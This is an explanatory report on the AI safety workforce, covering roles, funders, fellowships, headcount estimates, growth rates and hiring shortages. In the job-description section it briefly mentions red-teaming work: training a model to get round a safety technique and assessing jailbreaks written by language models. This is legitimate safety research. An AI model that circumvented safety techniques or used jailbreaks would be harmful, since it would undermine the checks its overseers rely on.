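# The AI safety workforce: its size, its growth and its hiring shortages

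## Who works on AI safety, and for whom

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One branch, technical AI safety, covers alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a trained model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). The other, AI governance, covers the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that steer AI development. Both branches depend on people who run the organizations, train newcomers and distribute funding. The field is small, with published estimates of its workforce starting at roughly a thousand people.

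Those estimates are usually in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so a professor who spends a fifth of her working year on safety research adds 0.2. This allows part-time academics and company staff to be added together. But a first-year engineer counts the same as the head of a safety team, so FTE totals are a poor guide to shortages when one is much scarcer than the other.

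### The jobs

A research engineer builds and runs experiments. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an advertisement for a job paying $350,000 to $500,000 a year, includes two examples. One project is training a model to get round a safety technique, to test how robust the technique is. Another is building tools to assess jailbreaks written by language models, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Anthropic uses this title for both engineers and scientists, and the jobs overlap, but a research scientist has more say over which question to study. For one research scientist post, Anthropic wanted someone to lead research on new designs for reward models, which score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give the answers people prefer.

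Evaluators measure what AI systems can do. At METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, staff give models software tasks and work out the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds half the time. They have to keep writing harder tasks. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), METR was struggling to continue the measurement because the best models were completing too much of its test set. A security engineer at an AI company does the more familiar job of protecting something from theft, in this case the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. The engineer may also limit which computers the company's own AI agents can reach.

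A policy researcher might write a memo for a legislator's staff comparing two drafts of a reporting rule for AI companies. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers in Berkeley and London, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reported that governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts, in meetings, memos and briefs, and that many technically strong candidates do not know how government institutions work. These findings rest on the few interviews that concerned governance.

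Research managers support researchers without directing the research. At MATS, Daniel Filan, who did a PhD in AI and then decided against a research career, talks with fellows and their mentors, keeps projects moving and helps fellows plan their next step. Fellows estimate that this support lets them get 18 percent more done on average. Each manager supports about six fellows, so the estimated gain per manager is roughly one extra fellow's output (6 × 0.18 ≈ 1.1). Filan thinks it is plausible but not obvious that these estimates should be taken at face value.

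An operations lead keeps an organization running, and in a training nonprofit that can mean running admissions. At MATS, the *Program Talent Manager* (2026) designs applications, manages reviewers and prepares shortlists for mentors. MATS runs three or more admissions rounds a year, each with over 100 fellows and 50 mentors. Employers in the field call people in jobs like this generalists, a word they use for anyone hired for operations, programme management or organization-building, including people who have specialized in one of these for twenty years.

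Grantmakers decide which people and projects get philanthropic money, or advise the donors who decide. Fellows in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* placement process incoming proposals, interview outside experts and pitch neglected topics to researchers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the AI teams at the foundation Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Grants can lead directly to jobs. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a grantmaker recalls meeting a junior person who had just got a job at an organization that the grantmaker had funded to grow its headcount.

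Job titles are a poor guide to what a researcher is good at, so MATS also sorts people into types. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez of Anthropic, run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, create new agendas by linking theory and experiment. They often found organizations, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS. Amplifiers, such as Filan, raise other researchers' output through management and coordination. Many experienced researchers fit more than one type. In late 2025, employers mostly wanted iterators, though many expected that to change.

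### The employers, and who pays them

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay safety staff from the same revenue and investment as their other employees. MATS distinguishes between researchers at these labs, who test new safety ideas, and implementation engineers, who build those ideas into products. The engineers must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can study implementation work outside a lab, and labs rely heavily on their existing engineers to do it, so an outsider's realistic way in is usually a research post.

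Taxpayers fund government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test models and advise officials. In university groups, the university typically pays the professor, and outside grants help pay for students and computing. Customers and investors fund companies that sell safety tools, such as Gray Swan AI, which tests its customers' models for weaknesses.

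Nonprofits do much of the remaining work, and most of them depend on donations. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours notes in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that grants supply most of the funding for most organizations on its job board, and most of its own.

A large share of that money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, puts the foundation's public AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, came next with $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. Coefficient Giving's share is nearly three-quarters of what all the listed funders gave. This fraction is rough because many of the digest's numbers are best guesses from public information, some money is counted twice when funders give to one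 another, and the total excludes company and government spending. Coefficient Giving reports that its grants for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Some AI safety funders get their money from the same donors, so a nonprofit with grants from three funders may still depend on two households. Coefficient's main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightcone Commons, a fund that appeared in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

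Funding may become less concentrated. The digest's forecast for 2026 includes $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in this area in 2025. It also includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, which looks too high for AI alone, since Coefficient's advertisement for grantmakers lists roughly that figure for AI and biosecurity together.

The source of the money also affects pay. Coefficient's advertisement for a grantmaker offers $151,800 to $189,000, and Anthropic's minimum for a research engineer is almost twice the top of that range. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that some of the people the foundation tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and that it will not match such offers.

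### From a first course to leading research

Someone who wants to do safety research usually begins with a short course or a student group. The next step is a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term placement in which a newcomer does safety work under a mentor. A first job follows for those who do well, and some years later a few become research leads, senior researchers who set a research direction and supervise others. The programmes along the way differ a good deal in length and pay. These terms come from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels:

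| Programme | Length | What participants get |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA, an engineering bootcamp in London | 4–5 weeks | Travel, accommodation and meals |
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing |
| LASR Labs, team research in London | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food and travel support |
| Astra Fellowship in Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
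| MATS Residency, for independent researchers | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year |

A career in AI safety can pass through several kinds of role. Avery Griffin applied to AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, in late 2021. That led to a grant, which let Griffin quit a job and do research full time. Griffin then joined MATS as a researcher and later worked there as a research manager. MATS started as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with five fellows in its first cohort. It now takes around 100 at a time, and MATS reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

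The steps vary in length because different factors determine how long each one takes. A course has a fixed syllabus, and a motivated engineer can work through ARENA's published materials alone. A fellowship lasts as long as a small research project, but its application and start dates add waiting time. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on September 6, 2026, more than four months before the start date, and anyone who missed the deadline had to wait for the summer round.

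Getting a first job depends on a vacancy and on evidence that an employer trusts. MATS's interviewees gave most weight to having worked with the candidate directly, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew, and a newcomer cannot get either by studying harder. The last step, becoming a research lead, is the slowest because it requires research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and scope them well without guidance. People develop it by picking questions and finding out, often months later, whether they chose well. Some employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short even to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

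Generalists have no such path into the field, or at least a much less visible one. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer. She took courses, attended conferences and nearly finished two substantial volunteer projects for safety organizations, including a complete website rebrand and redesign. Advisers and people she met kept telling her that the field needed her skills. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no contracted work.

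### Vacancies and rejections

Marais's experience is one side of a recurring contradiction: employers say they cannot find people, while capable people say they cannot get hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes both problems, drawing on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into the field and seven organization leaders and talent specialists. One organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, yet interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on the same problem, so the sample probably leans towards the frustrated, but a hiring manager also said that at least 20 candidates in a typical round looked immediately qualified to advance.

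Coefficient Giving's search for grantmakers shows the same pattern at a single employer. While its staff were describing the field as extremely short of grantmakers, an anonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum with the username "schizoid rentoid" posted what was apparently a rejection email from that hiring round. According to the email, the round drew over 1,500 applications. The foundation has not confirmed the email, but the number is in line with other accounts. As early as 2023, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* included a guess that most technology companies working on safety received more than 100 applications per position.

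When these accounts mention hundreds of rejections, that is the number of people turned down for a single vacancy. Individual applicants tend to report the time they spent, such as hundreds of hours on courses and applications. One senior professional reported an eight-stage process that took eight months, for a job managing a small team.

The seniority of advertised jobs explains part of the contradiction, since a field can be short of senior staff and have far too many junior applicants at the same time. On June 17, 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organizations, excluding the frontier labs. Four (about 6 percent) were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small and misses jobs that employers fill through their networks.

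That does not explain why employers also turn away experienced professionals. According to MATS, senior researchers can supervise only so many people, so organizations hire only those who need almost no supervision. Many interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* instead blame the way employers select candidates. They say employers screen for familiarity with the AI safety community and have trouble judging careers made elsewhere. The two explanations call for different spending. More training places would do little about a lack of supervisors, while better hiring could fill some posts from existing applicants.

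## Counting the workforce and measuring its growth

Published estimates of the size of the AI safety workforce differ by about a factor of three, mostly because they use different criteria for whom to include. The choice of estimate affects measured growth, since a thousand recruits would double a field of one thousand people but add only a third to a field of three thousand. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, is the best documented estimate and puts the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. McAleese lists every organization he counted, with his estimate of its safety staff, which has allowed several readers to check his work.

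Anyone repeating the count would again have to decide what qualifies as AI safety, list the organizations that do it, estimate how many staff at each one work on it, and check for omissions and double entries.

### Building the list

McAleese is interested in the risks of very advanced AI, and his first count, in 2022, included only work on existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). It left out topics such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars. His 2025 list is looser in practice. It includes institutes with a broad interest in AI ethics and groups that study jailbreaks, which are as relevant to misuse by people as to harmful behavior by the AI itself.

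He counts by organization, which is manageable for one person because most employers have a staff page on their website. But the count may miss a professor who does safety research in an ordinary computer science department, without a group or centre labelled as AI safety.

McAleese found organizations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results, and Ryan Kidd of MATS gave him additional data. For each organization, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The guess is fairly reliable for a nonprofit with six people on its website, but much less so for a university institute where some staff study AI safety and others study AI and literature, because he also has to guess what share of the staff work on safety.

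In 2022 he counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs this way. In September 2025 he counted 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organizations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. After readers found errors and omissions, he revised the counts to 604 technical FTEs at 67 organizations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. Both versions round to a total of 1,100.

More than half of the technical organizations have five or fewer FTEs, and together they account for only about a fifth of the technical total. The six largest are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29), which together make up over a third. Checking the figures for large employers is therefore more useful than looking for missing small organizations. Adding an overlooked three-person nonprofit would raise the technical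 total by half a percent, compared with 13 percent if Anthropic's true figure were three times the estimate.

### Errors and omissions

Apart Research, which runs research sprints and supports newcomers, originally appeared twice in the technical list, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers at its events. McAleese said it was a mistake, and the revised list has one row with 30. Some other organizations are deliberately included in both the technical and the non-technical lists. The AI Security Institute, for example, has 50 people in the first and 25 in the second.

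Counts for broad institutes are harder to correct. McAleese estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, had 25 non-technical FTEs. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them, or about six, did work relevant to the risks of transformative AI, and expected similar overcounting at other broad groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese said that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction for each organization and might have been too generous. He offered to lower the Leverhulme figure, but the published table still lists 25.

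Other readers thought the total was too low. McAleese had listed 10 technical FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a researcher there estimated 18. The researcher also said that the list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety, and academics who work almost entirely on safety without using the name. He thought McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organizations, a useful figure but considerably smaller than the number of people working on AI safety. McAleese agreed that he was using the first number as a proxy for the second, and said he might add an "other" category for people outside the listed organizations.

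One reader used McAleese's own revisions to estimate how many people his count misses. In 2022, McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people were doing technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that figure to over 100. If he raised it because he tends to discover groups years after they start, his 2025 count must also miss some groups. The reader calculated that the true total could be 50 to 100 percent higher than McAleese's count of 604 technical FTEs, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

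This check probably overstates the problem. McAleese replied that the longer list explained only some of the revision. He had also changed how he estimated past years, which raises the early figures even if he has found no new groups. The objection about academics and Chinese institutes is more convincing because it concerns people known to exist, though nobody has counted them.

### Safety staff at the frontier labs

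The list's weakest numbers are those for the labs. McAleese gives OpenAI 15 technical FTEs, Anthropic 40 and Google DeepMind 30, or 85 in total. One commenter was surprised that Anthropic and DeepMind had so few, and another thought that DeepMind's safety team alone now had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he had estimated the numbers from the labs' research agendas and publications, including only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that this could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

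He also counted governance staff inconsistently across the labs. A reader could not see why the non-technical list included DeepMind but not other frontier companies with governance teams. The published table now has 10 people each for OpenAI and DeepMind, but still none for Anthropic.

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) reported a much higher figure for the labs on March 18, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to the column, 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety, or about 3.4 percent. The labs declined to give Olson staff numbers, so she got the count from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London.

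Glass.ai's software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people whose work related to safety. The firm defined safety work broadly, including security and efforts to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis, as well as alignment. It also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay people for finding flaws in their systems.

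OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low, and again declined to provide their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai found 119 people, said that this figure "materially understates" its safety staff because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards may not mention safety on her LinkedIn profile. But outsiders cannot judge how large the understatement is unless the companies release their numbers, and a company has an obvious interest in defining safety work broadly.

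What happens to the total if Glass.ai is closer to the truth? The simplest recount takes McAleese's 85 lab staff out of his technical total and puts the 373 in their place. With his original total of 620, this gives 908. With the revised total it gives 892:

| | McAleese's revised count | With Glass.ai's lab figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 85 | 373 |
| All other technical organizations | 519 | 519 |
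| Total | 604 | 892 |
| Labs' share of the total | 14% | 42% |

The second column gives a rough indication of how much the labs matter, but the sum of its two parts is not really a workforce total. McAleese counts full-time equivalents (FTEs) on research teams, while Glass.ai counts individuals, including security staff and people who protect users' mental health. The 519 would also be larger if McAleese had applied Glass.ai's definition to universities and nonprofits. Bug bounty participants may not be employees at all, and a temporary fellow at a lab may also belong to an outside programme. The two counts are half a year apart, and the 373 includes xAI, which is not on McAleese's list. Some of the 373 could also be policy staff already counted among his non-technical FTEs.

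The change in the labs' share matters more to a funder than the change in the total, because funders have little influence over how many people the labs hire. On McAleese's definition, six in seven technical safety workers are outside the three big labs, in places that philanthropists and governments can fund directly, compared with fewer than three in five on the mixed definition. Increasing the whole workforce by a tenth would therefore be harder for a foundation on the mixed definition.

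### Wider estimates

Some estimates are based on a definition and general knowledge of the field rather than a list. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites the total of 1,100 but says it may be an undercount, because it includes only organizations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours itself estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans at most economically valuable mental work. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

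That estimate covers several kinds of risk, including misuse of AI to make weapons or seize political power. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on alignment and control alone at "probably around 1,000". Control means methods for using an AI system safely even if its goals turn out to be bad. For many of the other risks, the charity puts the number of people in the tens.

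Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has given a higher number. In an undated reply to a reader of his newsletter, he said he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people working on misalignment, based on his knowledge of the organizations in the field. His number is perhaps two or more times the charity's for much the same question, and neither has published a calculation that would explain the difference. Todd added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, but that these had not come out.

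For most planning purposes, 1,100 is best treated as a low estimate of the number of people at organizations that specialize in AI safety. A few thousand is a plausible guess at everyone doing relevant work, including people in university departments and company teams whom the list misses. The smaller number is more useful to a training programme working out how many graduates its usual employers can hire, while the larger guess is more useful for judging whether society as a whole is neglecting the problem.

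### Two growth rates from one post

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* supports two very different estimates of growth. McAleese fits an exponential curve to his technical data and finds that FTEs grew 21 percent a year and the number of organizations 24 percent. But he also reports that the whole field grew from 400 FTEs in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, which works out to about 40 percent a year ((1,100/400)^(1/3) ≈ 1.40).

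The rates differ partly because the 21 percent covers only technical work, and covers the whole period from 2010 to 2025. Technical FTEs went from 300 to 604 between the two counts, or 26 percent a year, which is not far from the fitted 21 percent. The non-technical figure went from 100 to 500, which would be 71 percent a year, and this raises the combined rate to 40 percent.

The rest comes from changes to the list. McAleese's 2025 data include organizations that existed in 2022 but that he missed or rated much lower then. For example, he settled on about four people at the Leverhulme Centre in 2022, after a reader complained about his estimate, and listed 25 three years later. If the employee who put the relevant share at a quarter is right, the centre has barely grown, and nearly all of the increase comes from a change in what McAleese counts.

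The 2025 tables include founding years, so it is possible to work out what they imply for 2022 by adding up the organizations that already existed then. This gives 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, or 680 in total instead of 400:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As counted at the time** | | | |
| Technical | 300 | 604 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Both | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
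| **From the 2025 tables** | | | |
| Technical | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Non-technical | 294 | 489 | 18% |
| Both | 680 | 1,093 | 17% |

The lower half of the table has a separate fault, because for the 2025 post McAleese assumed that every organization has had its present number of staff since it was founded. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it started, which is more than half of his total for that year. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then working on extreme risks from AI, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organization grew steadily from its founding to its size at the time, which is more realistic for most of them but would be wrong for a group that hired quickly and then stopped.

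Assuming a constant size makes the past workforce look bigger and its growth look slower. It also lowers the fitted 21 percent, since a curve that starts too high rises less steeply. Comparing the two headline totals overstates growth, because it counts every newly noticed organization as growth. The true rate since 2022 is therefore probably between 16 and 26 percent a year for technical work. For the whole field the range is 17 to 40 percent, which is too wide to be much help, since a workforce doubles in about four and a half years at the low end and about two at the high end.

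McAleese's growth rate for non-technical work, approximately 30 percent a year, can only be an average over the period, because he found that a straight line fitted the data well. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage falls as the total rises. As further evidence of growth in governance, he notes that 45 researchers used the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and over 300 do now. Interest has clearly grown, but researchers choose their own tags, and some of the 300 were presumably doing similar work before the term became common.

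A researcher could measure growth more accurately by taking the organizations on the 2025 list, adding those that have closed, finding archived copies of their staff pages from 2022, and applying the same rules to both years. A few days' work on the 20 largest employers would probably narrow the range a good deal, though not for the labs, which do not publish full staff lists.

### Growth in capabilities staff

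A common worry is that the number of people working on capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful, is growing faster than the number of safety researchers. One commenter on McAleese's post wrote that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and DeepMind had each more than tripled, and that the yearly number of machine learning papers was doubling about every two years. From these figures, the commenter concluded that capabilities work was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety.

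The figures for companies and papers imply different annual growth rates: 78 percent for a tenfold increase in four years, 32 percent for a tripling over the same period, and 41 percent for a doubling every two years. OpenAI's total headcount is also a poor measure of its research staff, because a company with popular products hires many people to sell and support them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, analysed job advertisements at the leading labs and found that sales and related jobs had risen within a year from 18 to 28 percent of open roles at OpenAI, and from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic. A growing part of the labs' expansion therefore has little to do with capabilities research, although the share of these jobs among existing staff will change more slowly than their share of vacancies.

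The publication data avoid this problem but have others, since a paper may have ten authors and many papers on machine learning do nothing to advance the most capable systems. The commenter's 30 to 40 percent is a reasonable guess, and technical safety work is probably growing more slowly than that, though how much more slowly is uncertain. If safety staff grow by 26 percent a year and capabilities staff by 30 percent, the ratio between them changes very little in three years. If safety staff grow by 16 percent and capabilities staff by 40 percent, there would be about 75 percent more capabilities staff per safety researcher after three years.

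The size of the gap today is easier to estimate than its growth. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared some 300 technical safety researchers with an estimated 100,000 or more people working on machine learning, a ratio of about one to 300. It also put OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which worked on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, at about seven of the roughly 400 employees OpenAI had at the time, or one in 57. This ratio can't be compared with Glass.ai's one in 30 to judge whether labs now take safety more seriously, because the essay counted a single team, while Glass.ai looked for anyone with safety-related work at four companies.

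### Departures

All these growth rates are net of departures, and nobody appears to have published the rate at which people leave the field. The available evidence is a list of prominent cases. According to Olson's column in Mint, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, quit in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI early the same year and warned that it was designing its models for engagement at the expense of users' welfare.

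The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI "rebuild lost safety team capacity". McAleese's data cannot confirm or contradict this loss, because he gives each organization a constant size. He counts 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI in every year from 2016 to 2025, so his data don't show when a whole team forms or disbands.

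His list does show three closures, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the New York University Alignment Research Group, and the technical research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with 25 FTEs between them. But neither a closure nor a resignation necessarily means that someone has left the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, reappears in the non-technical list as an advocacy group with a staff of five. To measure departures from the field, someone would have to follow individuals over several years and record whether their next job was also in safety.

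Anyone planning recruitment needs the missing figure for how many people leave each year. A technical workforce of 604 needs 127 recruits to grow by 21 percent in a year if nobody leaves. If 10 percent leave, a figure chosen only for illustration, it needs 187, almost a third of whom replace people who left.

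## Deciding whether money, people or managers are the main shortage

Recruiting 187 researchers in a year would achieve little if nobody had time to supervise them or money to pay them. Workforce planners therefore need to find the binding constraint, the input whose increase would now raise output most per unit of cost. AI safety could use more of almost everything, so listing what it lacks helps less than comparing what one more manager, one more junior and some extra money would each add.

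An invented research nonprofit has three managers and 20 junior researchers. Each manager can supervise six juniors. A junior finishes one project a year with a supervisor and a fifth of a project without one, so the nonprofit completes 18.4 projects a year (18 + 2 × 0.2). It could hire another junior, hire another manager, or buy computing that speeds up existing work enough to add 0.3 projects a year.

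| Addition | Annual cost | Extra projects a year | Extra projects per $100,000 | The same, after hiring one manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A junior | $150,000 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Computing | $100,000 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A manager | $250,000 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0 |

Hiring the manager is the best choice, because the two unsupervised juniors become fully productive. But with four managers, the nonprofit can supervise four more juniors, so hiring another junior would then add a whole project, while a fifth manager would add nothing. Many safety organizations are so small that a single hire can change what they need most.

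The value of a donation depends on whom the nonprofit can hire. If a suitable manager is available, $100,000 buys 0.64 of a project. If the nonprofit has searched for a year without finding one, it spends the money on computing instead, which buys 0.30 of a project. Donations and recruitment can therefore both matter, and each makes the other more valuable.

The main shortage also differs between employers. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two organizations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, which barely covers its current costs, and has turned away several good people who asked for work. A $200,000 donation would go unspent at the first organization but would probably let the second hire someone within months.

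Some employers lack both money and people, for instance if they could expand a simple operating model at once, but only with expensive staff whose skills are rare and hard to measure. In a 2018 survey discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, several organizations said that neither funding nor hiring was holding them back. They may have lacked managers, or a clear enough plan for what new staff would do.

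80,000 Hours sometimes uses a narrower definition, in which an organization is "talent constrained" if someone able to take a reasonably important job there would typically help it more by doing the job than by earning money elsewhere and donating it. This definition is useful for choosing a career, but the result depends on how much the person could earn elsewhere. A nonprofit that needs a community organizer looks more constrained than one that needs a chief operating officer, even if each hire would add the same value, because community organizers have less to donate.

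### An economist's tests

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a lasting gap between the number of workers employers want and the number willing to work at the prevailing pay and conditions. The best evidence is a growing number of vacancies that take longer to fill. Pay should also rise relative to occupations with similar requirements, unless a regulator or other third party sets it. Employers may lower their minimum qualifications, train people themselves, reorganize the work or turn some of it down.

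The researchers looked at four American occupations in which shortages had been reported, including pharmacists and special education teachers, and found that none of them had a shortage at the time of the study. They did the study during a deep recession, which probably explains much of the result. Pharmacists had been scarce some years before, when grocery stores were opening pharmacies and existing pharmacies were extending their hours. Pay went up, and employers' demand then fell.

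The tests have limits because no clear line separates a shortage from a tight labour market, and official job categories are often too broad. American statistics, for example, put all computer programmers in one occupation, though an employer may need someone who knows a particular programming language. Employers' complaints are even weaker evidence. In a 2011 survey for a manufacturers' trade association, 74 percent of firms said that a lack of skilled production workers was significantly harming their ability to expand or become more productive. When the researchers Paul Osterman and Andrew Weaver asked manufacturers a similar question soon afterwards, only 16 percent called a lack of skilled workers a major obstacle to financial success.

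These tests give mixed results for AI safety. Some jobs stay open for months, but pay is harder to interpret. Labs compete for engineers with the whole technology industry, so engineers' pay can rise even if safety researchers in particular are not scarce. A better test would compare the pay of safety staff with that of other machine learning staff over several years, but nobody seems to have published the figures.

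Hiring standards do not appear to be falling, at least for newcomers to research. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and many take fewer people than they have room for. An employer who badly needed more juniors would normally take the next-best candidates. A shortage of supervisors or overcautious selection would explain the unfilled places better than a shortage of applicants.

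### Why a shortage can last while pay rises

In the simplest account of a labour market, employers soon end a shortage by raising pay. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained why this had not happened for American engineers and scientists in the 1950s. Employers take time to raise their offers. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, the salary needed to fill every post keeps rising too, and actual salaries stay below it.

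A companion paper by Arrow (1958), *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, sets out the mathematics for several connected markets. For a single market, the model needs three numbers. The first, *e*, is the number of posts that growing demand adds each year at any given salary. The second, *r*, is the number of unfilled posts removed by each $10,000 rise in pay, as more people apply and some employers decide they can do without. The third, *k*, is how fast employers raise pay, in units of $10,000 a year for each unfilled post. The number of unfilled posts rises towards *e* / (*k* × *r*) and stays there, while pay rises by *e* / *r* units of $10,000 every year.

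Suppose that AI safety organizations want 20 more research managers each year, that each $10,000 rise in pay reduces the number of unfilled posts by ten, and that employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for each unfilled post. The number of unfilled posts settles at 20, where pay rises by $20,000 a year, just enough to offset the growth in demand. If employers raised pay by $2,000 for each unfilled post instead, only ten posts would be unfilled, but pay would still rise by $20,000 a year. These numbers are made up, and real demand would not grow at a constant rate forever, but vacancies can persist in this way even when higher pay attracts people.

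Employers are slow to react to a shortage because they are often unsure what the right salary is, and many have pay ceilings, as Folk (1968) points out in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*. An employer who offers less than the going rate can still keep many of its experienced staff and fill some of its vacancies, so the policy seems to work. But the employer may lose its best engineers, and because quality is hard to measure, the decline can go too far for a pay rise to reverse it.

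Folk distinguishes this delay from a "controlled price" shortage, in which an employer cannot or will not pay the market salary at all. American public schools in the 1950s paid all teachers on a single scale, so they could not offer more to those who taught mathematics. As a result, untrained teachers taught a substantial part of high school mathematics classes. Folk writes that to employers with such ceilings, engineers "are simply not worth their cost".

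Much of the nonprofit part of AI safety fits this second description better. Coefficient Giving has said it will not match what the labs pay, and most nonprofits could not afford to. *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, notes a similar criticism by the writer Vipul Naik. He argues that organizations that call themselves talent-constrained may just be paying too little, though he grants that there are considerations against this view.

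An employer that offers a higher salary to attract a new employee may have to raise everyone else's pay too. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an employer with ten equally paid staff raises salaries by 10 percent to attract one more person. The new employee gets 1.1 times the old salary, and the rises for the other ten add up to another full salary, so the hire costs 2.1 times the old salary. People who care little about money may not respond to the higher offer. But an employer that hasn't tried offering more for a post hasn't shown that a higher salary wouldn't fill it.

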